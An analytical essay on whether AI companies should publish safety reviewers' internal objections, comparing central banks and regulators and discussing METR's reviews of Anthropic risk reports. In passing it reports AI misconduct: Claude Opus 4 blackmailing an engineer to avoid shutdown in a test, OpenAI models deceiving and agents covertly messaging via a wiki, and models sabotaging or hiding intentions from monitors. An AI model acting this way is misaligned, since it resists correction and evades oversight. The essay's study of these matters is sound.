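The small job market should weaken the effect on effort. A safety specialist's likely next employers often know her work already, and in Holmstrom's model one more observation then adds little. But a public objection could still cost her a job at another developer, even if it impressed an evaluator such as METR. That may be partly why some of the strongest criticism comes from people who are leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about "how hard it is to truly let our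 values govern our actions", quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But some current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also criticised the pace of AI development under their own names.

Competitors have the expertise to spot a weak test, which gives reviewers a reason to work carefully, but they can also repeat a reviewer's doubts to customers. Politicians may look for someone to blame. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. A reviewer who expects such questions will check the logs more carefully, but she may hesitate to write down that nobody checked them last time.

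Redacting secrets affects a safety review more than a debate on interest rates. The Fed can usually remove a foreign banker's name without changing the argument. In a biology review, the dangerous detail may be the entire reason for a reviewer's doubt. If she knows that the company will redact that detail, she can write about it freely, but outsiders cannot credit her for work they never see. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of the same name, notes that some known weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version.

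The rarity of disasters discourages reviewers from warning about them, for the reasons given in the section on holding back. But outsiders can soon check some of a reviewer's other statements. If she writes that a model cannot complete a ten-hour programming task, somebody will probably test this within weeks of the model's release. Publication should therefore encourage careful and honest predictions about what a model can do, but do much less for warnings that someone will use it to cause harm.

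Short deadlines limit how much extra effort can help. A reviewer with two days left would also be publishing her first thoughts, and Madison and Greenspan believed privacy mattered most for those.

On balance, these differences suggest that publication would reduce candour more at an AI company than it did at the Fed. The effect on effort is harder to predict.

### Lawyers and investors

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A memo in which a reviewer predicted the harm is valuable evidence, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to keep doubts out of writing, as Google and Meta apparently tried to do. That threat may be growing. *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down* (Tangermann, 2026) raised the prospect of a wave of product-liability suits after AI models broke into real companies' systems.

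Strict liability might make companies less afraid of written doubts. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing interest in this rule, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A reviewer's memo would then matter less, because the victim would not have to prove carelessness. The memo could still increase punitive damages, which often depend on what the company knew. Kahn also mentions drawbacks of strict liability, including possible harm to open-source AI.

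Plaintiffs have already used accounts of how AI companies test their models. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. They drew on what employees had told the press, so the allegation reached court even though the review records were private.

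In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent its independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive. He sent it in 2023 as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Musk had not yet sued, so the lawsuit cannot have caused his caution. The memo was not a safety review, but the testimony shows that a senior researcher at an AI developer thought some criticism too risky to send in an ordinary email.

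American securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, but courts rarely punish vague optimism, so specific statements are riskier than vague ones. Consumer law has a similar effect. According to ZURB, a lawyer told TechCrunch that a company could face a deceptive-marketing claim if it broke a very specific safety promise.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a company's statement that it believed its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine the basis for it. A company could be liable, for example, if it says it believes its conduct is lawful although its lawyers have advised otherwise. But the Court did not expect companies to disclose every disagreement. It said that a company's opinion would not be misleading if the company failed to mention that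 "a single junior attorney expressed doubts" when six senior colleagues approved.

*Omnicare* concerned the document a company files when it sells shares to the public. If courts reasoned the same way about system cards, a developer could say that it believed a model was below a danger threshold without mentioning one dissenter among seven reviewers. Its legal position would be much weaker if most of them had disagreed. Publishing the dissent would answer investors' complaints that the company had hidden it, but would also help an accident victim show that someone had foreseen the danger. A company's lawyers could reasonably disagree about which risk was greater.

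### Criticism that Anthropic published

Anthropic has released at least one full review by its own staff. It accompanied the pilot sabotage report of October 2025, which assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act against people's interests in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. According to Bowman and colleagues, the internal reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but published without waiting for a consensus. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the lead author describes the internal team as "basically writing a critique".

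Two named employees thus criticised their employer's safety argument in public, but the circumstances made this fairly easy. Criticism was their job, they agreed with the conclusion, and no launch depended on their review, because Anthropic (2025) had already decided the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers held anything back, because there is no similar review written only for colleagues to compare with this one.

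METR reviewed the same report from outside over about ten weeks, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. An earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant criticisms, while the published one contained 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the points, so the drop is not necessarily a sign of self-censorship. Some of the criticisms in the published version were also new.

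One of METR's questions led to better evidence. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of deception. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this training pressure to the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed the report. Supporters of publication hope it will lead to this kind of checking. But METR asked its question in private, so a confidential outside review might have achieved as much.

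METR also tried to check whether staff would contradict their employer. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, then sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's, but one interview is too little evidence to show how freely staff would speak.

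The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), took three weeks and examined a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. This time it listed what it had removed and also prepared its original review for release, which lets readers see how the criticism changed.

Readers still cannot see everything that changed METR's mind, because it withdrew or softened some criticisms after Anthropic gave it private explanations. But METR did disclose some awkward facts it learned this way. For example, Anthropic told METR that experiments on the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed had flaws, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had flaws nobody had caught.

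Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but did not use it, and METR changed only one minor criticism, to protect confidential information about training. METR also said openly that it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. An unused veto can still influence a reviewer, particularly one that will want access again next year. METR has said it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

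METR's review came too late to influence the launch. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which suggests that outside reviewers can learn something from a release.

In May 2026, METR again published both an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about automated research. In the original, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR withdrew its criticism of how Anthropic had presented the evidence, because it expected the company to correct the report. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model. A record of votes would have shown only METR's agreement with Anthropic, not its objection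 to the reasoning.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review for the August 2026 report but did not. The report includes a review by Claude. Mowshowitz writes that Claude shared one of his concerns, that a company may shape its models to do well on the measures it knows it will use. Claude has no career to protect in the usual sense, but Anthropic trains it, so its criticism is hardly independent.

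### After the blackmail headlines

If companies suffer for publishing bad news, they may publish less of it. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one experiment, staff placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a social media backlash against Anthropic over the blackmail and over another test in which the model reported unethical behaviour to the authorities. Goldman thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid similar treatment.

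Her examples of reticence do not show that this happened, because they came before the backlash. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before its model card, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. Anthropic itself later published the sabotage reports. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models acting deceptively (Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026).

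There are also signs that companies withhold bad news. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) wrote that the company seemed to have known for many months before this became public. But nothing links the delay to the reaction against Anthropic. The later disclosures are equally weak evidence of what companies would volunteer, because California has required some reporting since January 2026.

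Companies also control which research their staff may publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing former researchers, that Google DeepMind had become reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. That December, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research on AI's possible economic harms, and that some staff had left partly because of this. In such cases, researchers have already found or said something unwelcome, and the company decides whether outsiders will hear it.

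### What outsiders can check

One argument for publishing deliberations is that readers can't check a company's conclusions from its system cards. Researchers have assessed the cards and related disclosures, but each assessment measures something different.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores Anthropic on specific disclosures. The company received 3 out of 18 points on the indicators about training data. For 11 of the 15 indicators it failed, it had replied that the information was proprietary. The low score matters to anyone who wants to know how Anthropic built its models, but it does not show whether reviewers disagreed over a launch.

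*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how Anthropic presents its results and compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula found similar problems at the other companies. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about comparisons with competitors' models and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

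Simula's most serious criticism is about how prominently Anthropic reported a bad result. British government testers found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic included this result in the card, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula considered this the clearest case of the company presenting the model as better than the evidence showed, and found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers of Anthropic's card could not tell whether anyone at the company had argued for giving the result more prominence.

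In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether readers can follow a company's reasoning from a test result to a decision. The strongest documents made clear how the company had measured a danger, what threshold it had applied, what safeguards it had added and how much risk remained. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 did well because the company said that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability and had added protections for that reason. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o was easier to read, but readers can easily remember a label such as "medium" risk without remembering the method behind it.

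These assessments suggest that developers could make their cards much easier to check without publishing internal debate. They could release more test settings, put the worst results near the top and explain what evidence would have changed the decision. Even a card that met all these standards could omit a disagreement about what the results meant. Another limit is that developers control the documents by which the public judges them, as Samadi (2026) notes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*.

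### What employees say about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November 2026 many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Two months earlier, Marks had told Fortune that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

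These fears and the calm tone of a system card are not enough to show that publication silences reviewers. That would take separate evidence for three claims: that public documents omit internal doubts, that reviewers voice fewer doubts, and that publication causes either one.

The first claim is the best supported. METR's reviews mention private explanations that do not appear in Anthropic's reports, and companies openly redact some weaknesses. Mills provides weaker support because the employees were worried about unreleased models, most of which have no system card from which a company could have omitted those doubts. Model 2 is an exception because Anthropic's August report covered it. Staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A better test would compare reviewers' comments on a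 released model with its published system card.

Mills's report is some evidence against the second claim. Her sources described debates inside the companies, so at least some employees were telling colleagues what they feared. Others may still have kept quiet. Alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them. If Marks is right about senior employees, junior ones may know less about the strongest models, or may be equally worried but less willing to say so.

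There is very little evidence for the third claim. Developers seldom publish their deliberations, so publication can hardly be the main reason doubts are missing from the public record. The company writes the card, wants to sell the model and has secrets to protect, which would be enough to explain most omissions. Fear of leaks and lawsuits may also make reviewers more careful, but that is not an effect of planned publication.

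To measure the effect of publication, researchers would have to compare reviewers who expected outside readers with similar reviewers who did not. Anthropic's pilot made no such comparison, and METR, Simula, Stanford and Axios were answering other questions. A developer could copy the BMJ's trial by telling a random half of its reviewers, before they opened the draft, that it would publish their comments. Experts who did not know who had been told could then count the real errors each reviewer found and the doubts each raised. Since one company has far fewer reviewers than a medical journal, the trial would probably detect only a large effect unless several developers took part.

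## What to publish, when and with whose names

Until someone runs such a trial, developers have to rely on weaker evidence when deciding what to publish. The decision is easier for system cards, which companies write for the public, than for reviewers' comments on drafts. Reviewers write those comments for their colleagues and may be less candid if they expect them to be published.

In *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) distinguished a government's outputs from its inputs. Outputs include its policies, its findings about air and water quality, and its estimates of costs and benefits. Inputs are who inside the government said what to whom, when and why. The Living Library gives the text of the American constitution as an example of an output and a transcript of the convention's debates as an example of an input. Sunstein wanted governments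 to publish far more outputs because people can use them, but he advised caution about inputs because publishing them can do a lot of harm and bring little benefit.

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that inputs and outputs overlap. Data that a government collects is an output, but it becomes an input once officials use it to write a rule. Inputs can also expose wrongdoing. In 2014, recorded phone calls showed that federal officials had agreed to restrict more than 37 square miles of airspace around Ferguson, Missouri, because local officials wanted to keep news helicopters away from protests.

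A virology score is likewise an output when a system card reports it and an input when a reviewer argues from it. But most safety documents are fairly clearly one or the other. System cards and evaluation reports are mainly outputs, and review records are inputs. The table applies the three views of publication to each.

| | If publication makes reviewers work harder | If it makes them hold back | If it moves the discussion off the record |
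|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Name the person answerable for each conclusion | Keep the company's single voice, but give the best argument on the other side | Let an outsider compare the card with the internal files |
| Evaluation report | Publish methods, results and authors' names | Publish finished tests, and keep early experiments private | Announce tests in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop one |
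| Review record | Publish signed comments soon after the release | Publish objections without names, or keep them private | Publish final positions, and don't rely on a transcript to capture the debate |

The three views hardly conflict over system cards. A company can explain what result would have changed its decision, and mark every redaction, without exposing anyone's unfinished thoughts. The views are also close on evaluation reports, where the main danger is that a company avoids tests that might embarrass it, as former Meta researchers alleged Meta did. If the company publishes a list of planned tests before it has any results, outsiders can ask about any that are missing from the report.

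The views diverge on review records, but there is some common ground. Reviewers could argue in private and then each write a final statement, knowing that the company will publish it. They could still change their minds before writing it, and readers could judge the work behind the statements. The Bank of England does something similar.

### The Bank of England's two days

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, whether it should publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. The Bank had long taped the meetings to help staff write the minutes, then deleted the tapes. Warsh listened to recordings and interviewed every current member of the committee for *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014).

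Warsh found that members behaved differently on the two days of each meeting. On the first, they tried out explanations for puzzles in the data, questioned one another and dropped ideas that failed. On the second, each made a more formal case for a particular interest rate, sometimes with selective evidence. He thought publication could badly damage the first discussion but would do little harm to the second, because members had nearly finished deliberating by then. He recommended publishing the second day's transcripts after five to ten years, along with the main staff briefings. The Bank would stop recording the first day, but its minutes would include more detail about what members had argued over and how much weight they gave to each side.

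The new policy took effect in March 2015, according to LSE. The Bank of England chose an eight-year lag, so the first transcripts were not due until March 2023, The Independent reported. The Bank scheduled the 2017 transcripts for release in January 2026.

Members' reasons now come out much sooner. Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, announced that the minutes would include paragraphs setting out individual members' views. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) appeared the day after a June meeting ended and gave the vote as 7–2. Bruce (2026), reporting for Reuters the same day, could name both dissenters and quote their arguments for a higher rate. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* record that investors largely welcomed the change, but investors only read these views, and the members who express them might become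 less candid.

Outsiders get signed reasons within a day, prepared statements after eight years, and only a summary of the free discussion. Signed votes have not stopped members from dissenting. By 2014, at least one member had dissented at about half of the committee's meetings, and members had outvoted the governor nine times since 1997. Warsh gave much of the credit to the principle that every member has one vote and answers for it. Reviewers at Anthropic lack that protection because they advise the executives who decide.

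A private first day also gives members an official place for conversations they might otherwise have elsewhere. Warsh had seen no attempt by Fed members to avoid the transcripts, but said that two or three of them often talked in the hallway. But his plan leaves researchers no recordings of the Bank's first day, so nobody can test whether it has stayed candid.

Warsh advised against this approach for the Bank's board that supervises individual banks, because its discussions rely on confidential information and could destabilise a bank if they became public. He also wanted to wait several years before considering it for the committee that guards against financial crises. Its members worry about unlikely disasters, so if they do their jobs well they will probably see "their greatest fears uncorroborated by events". Safety reviewers at AI companies also handle confidential information about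 one company and worry about unlikely disasters, so by Warsh's reasoning the case for publishing transcripts is weaker for them than for people who set interest rates.

### Signed dissents

Some institutions publish disagreement without publishing the discussion that led to it. The committee that assesses medicines for the European Medicines Agency has members from every EU country. European law requires it to seek a consensus. If it can't reach one, its opinion must contain the majority's position and the dissenting positions, with the reasons for each. The agency publishes the dissents, with the dissenters' names, in its assessment report on the drug.

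A dissenter there has to write an argument that other experts can check, which should encourage careful work. But she was nominated by her national regulator and does not work for the company whose drug she is judging. The FDA's reviewers do not work for drug companies either, but a reviewer at an AI company would be dissenting over her own employer's product.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets an employee who disagrees with it on a safety question decide how public to be. The employee can file what the agency calls a differing professional opinion. A panel of colleagues, including one chosen from names the employee suggests, studies the objection and advises a senior manager. The manager has to answer in writing, and the employee can appeal. Once the case is over, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

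Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The Associated Press reported his objection in August 2014, while his appeal was pending. The agency rejected the appeal the next month, but his managers had to explain why they thought he was wrong.

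An AI developer could adopt the duty to reply without publishing anything. That would help the virologist who thinks her colleagues have misread a result, because someone would have to answer her. But it would not remove the risk to her career. In an internal study in 2018, some employees of the nuclear agency who had raised differing views described what they saw as retaliation. If reviewers can choose whether to publish, those with the most to fear will tend to keep their objections private, so the published cases will make dissent look safer than it is.

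### Shields against lawsuits

Laws in aviation and medicine protect some candid records because investigators want people to keep producing them. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from releasing the audio from a cockpit voice recorder. The board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A court can order further disclosure if a fair trial requires it. Victims cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages.

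The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does something similar for American hospitals. Staff can report mistakes and near misses to specialist safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain those reports. The lawyers can still obtain the patient's medical record, so the law protects what colleagues say about a mistake without hiding the treatment itself.

Denmark provides striking evidence that legal protections increase reporting. Air traffic controllers there had been reluctant to report their mistakes because they could be punished and newspapers could obtain the reports. In 2001 parliament passed a law that kept the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. The air traffic service says it received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before.

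A rise this large is unlikely to be chance, but the same law made reporting compulsory, and managers campaigned for it, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from confidentiality alone. More reports do not prove that flying became safer, but they give investigators more chances to notice a pattern before it causes a crash.

Critics object that shields protect careless institutions as well as honest employees. In 2004 about four in five Florida voters approved a constitutional amendment giving patients access to hospitals' records of medical mistakes. Hospitals argued that the federal act overrode it, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled against them. Without these records, an injured patient may have no way to learn that the same mistake had happened at the hospital several times before.

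Openness does not always lead to more lawsuits, either. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, though claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan. The hospitals disclosed outputs, meaning what had happened and why, and did not need to publish what doctors had said about one another.

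A legislature could give AI reviewers similar legal protection, which might make companies less inclined to send sensitive research through their lawyers. The law would have to cover reviewers' comments but not test results, or a company could hide a dangerous result by attaching it to a memo. The legislature could also make protection conditional on giving a regulator the full record. Protection would help reviewers who worry about a jury reading their comments, but it wouldn't help those who worry about their manager's reaction.

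### Outside readers of the full record

A company can also let one trusted outsider read everything and say publicly whether the company's summary is fair. Reviewers then write for their colleagues and one informed reader, and competitors and the press need not see what they write.

Anthropic has gone furthest in trying this. In October it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish information that might help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. They should not own shares in the company they assess.

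METR's earlier reviews show some of what such a reader can do. For the March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report. It asked what kind of information each contained, whether the stated reason for redacting it was right, whether the company's interest outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It concluded that publishing the passages would not have told the public much more about the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released part of one and that the label on another was incomplete. In the 2025 pilot, METR suggested Anthropic describe some redacted evidence about how the models differed, and the company added a description to its report.

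An outside reader can also catch a summary that leaves out a change of mind. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first given a more worrying answer. Three had thought this likely within three months and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them. The system card disclosed the original answers, while the risk report gave only the final count. A company makes this kind of check possible by recording each reviewer's view before and after discussion.

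In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but hid how close it might be to 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

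#### What the company can still remove

The usefulness of the reader's statement depends on what the company lets the reader disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. People who read the assessment therefore know that they are taking METR's word for much of it. That is better than not knowing, but an outside expert still cannot check METR's reasoning.

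A veto is worse than a redaction because it can hide the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked its publication, because the work began under older terms, but removed nothing. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reported that under the new arrangement, six METR staff have access and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026).

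Other companies have accepted outside readers on looser terms. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw without any announcement at any time before it approved the use of its private information, so a company with something to hide could have left without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

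So far METR has mostly checked evidence and arguments about models, not whether a company has fairly reported its reviewers' disagreements. It could do that too by reading the comments and final positions, talking privately to reviewers, and reporting how many serious objections the public summary left out or softened. This would partly satisfy all three views. Reviewers would have an expert reader to impress, their half-formed doubts would stay out of the newspapers, and private interviews might uncover arguments missing from the file. But a reviewer who distrusts METR, or expects to apply for a job there, may still choose her words carefully.

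### Six reviewers and one release

Suppose a company asks six people whether to release a model. A virologist objects because two test results suggest the model could help a novice, and she wants another month of tests. A security engineer objects because he got past the safeguards in 4 of 200 attempts. A statistician opposes the release at first but changes her mind when a colleague shows that the answers from those four attempts were incomplete. A newcomer asks what the virology score measures and then supports the release. The engineer who built the safeguards supports it throughout, and so does the chair, who mentions that a competitor will launch on Thursday. The chief executive releases the model.

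| What the company publishes | What outsiders learn | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| System card alone | The company judged the model safe enough, with some uncertainty | Nobody by name |
| Minutes without names, including the objections | Two of six objected, their reasons and the replies | The two objectors, if readers can identify them |
| Signed dissents | The objectors' names and full arguments | The objectors now, and the other four if the model causes harm |
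| Full transcript after five years | Every argument, question and change of mind | The newcomer, the statistician and the chair |

If the developer publishes only a system card, the objectors risk annoying their managers, who know their views anyway. They may also share the blame if the model causes a disaster, since the public would assume everyone had agreed. The other four risk little unless a court obtains the internal record. Outside virologists cannot help, because they do not know which results worried their colleague.

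Unattributed minutes would inform readers, but leaving out names protects reviewers less on a small panel. Suppose two of six reviewers object. If outsiders know only who the six are, there are 15 possible pairs of objectors. If one objection is plainly from a virologist and the panel has only one, 5 pairs remain. If the other is plainly from the panel's only security engineer, both objectors are identified. The company could make the arguments vaguer to hide who made them, but that would also make them less useful. A better solution is to appoint two people from each field.

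Signed dissents give the virologist credit for her work and make it harder for the company to misstate her argument. They may also displease her employer, and some readers will think she was wrong if nothing bad happens. The security engineer, who is less sure of himself, may decide that four successes in 200 are not worth a public quarrel. The four who supported the release could be blamed for rejecting a published warning if the panel's membership is known. The statistician's change of mind stays hidden, although it might be the most informative event in the meeting.

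Only the transcript would reveal that a reviewer had changed her position. She might worry that her first position will look foolish, and a newcomer might not ask his question. The safeguards engineer could face awkward questions if the model later proved easy to misuse. The chair would probably avoid mentioning the competitor, or do so before the meeting. A five-year delay before publication would protect none of them from a lawsuit, because a court can demand the record at any time.

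For this panel, unattributed minutes with the objections and the company's replies seem the best of the four options, provided an outside reader confirms that they are fair. Other experts would have something to check while the model is still in use, and objectors would need less courage than if they had to sign. Reviewers would also have less reason to work for their reputations. The virologist should remain free to sign if she wants the credit.

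### What a lag costs

Warsh based his range of five to ten years partly on the British business cycle, which averages about six years, and partly on members' time in office, which is about five. He wanted members to feel free to change their views within a cycle but still care about their reputations when the transcripts came out. At the Bank, members serve for roughly as long as it takes to judge a decision.

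Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after the date on Fable 5.1's system card. At that pace, it would release about 26 more models before a transcript withheld for five years came out. If the virologist had found a flaw in a test, the company might repeat the flawed test on all those models before any outsider read her objection.

Even a lag of months can make an early warning much less useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after that date, and Anthropic had issued the system card for Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

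A developer could deal with this by publishing the objections and its replies on the day of the release and naming who wrote them years later. Delaying the names would weaken reviewers' career incentives, though some would still be cautious, as newcomers at the Fed apparently were. But outside experts would see the virologist's argument while the company could still run another month of tests.
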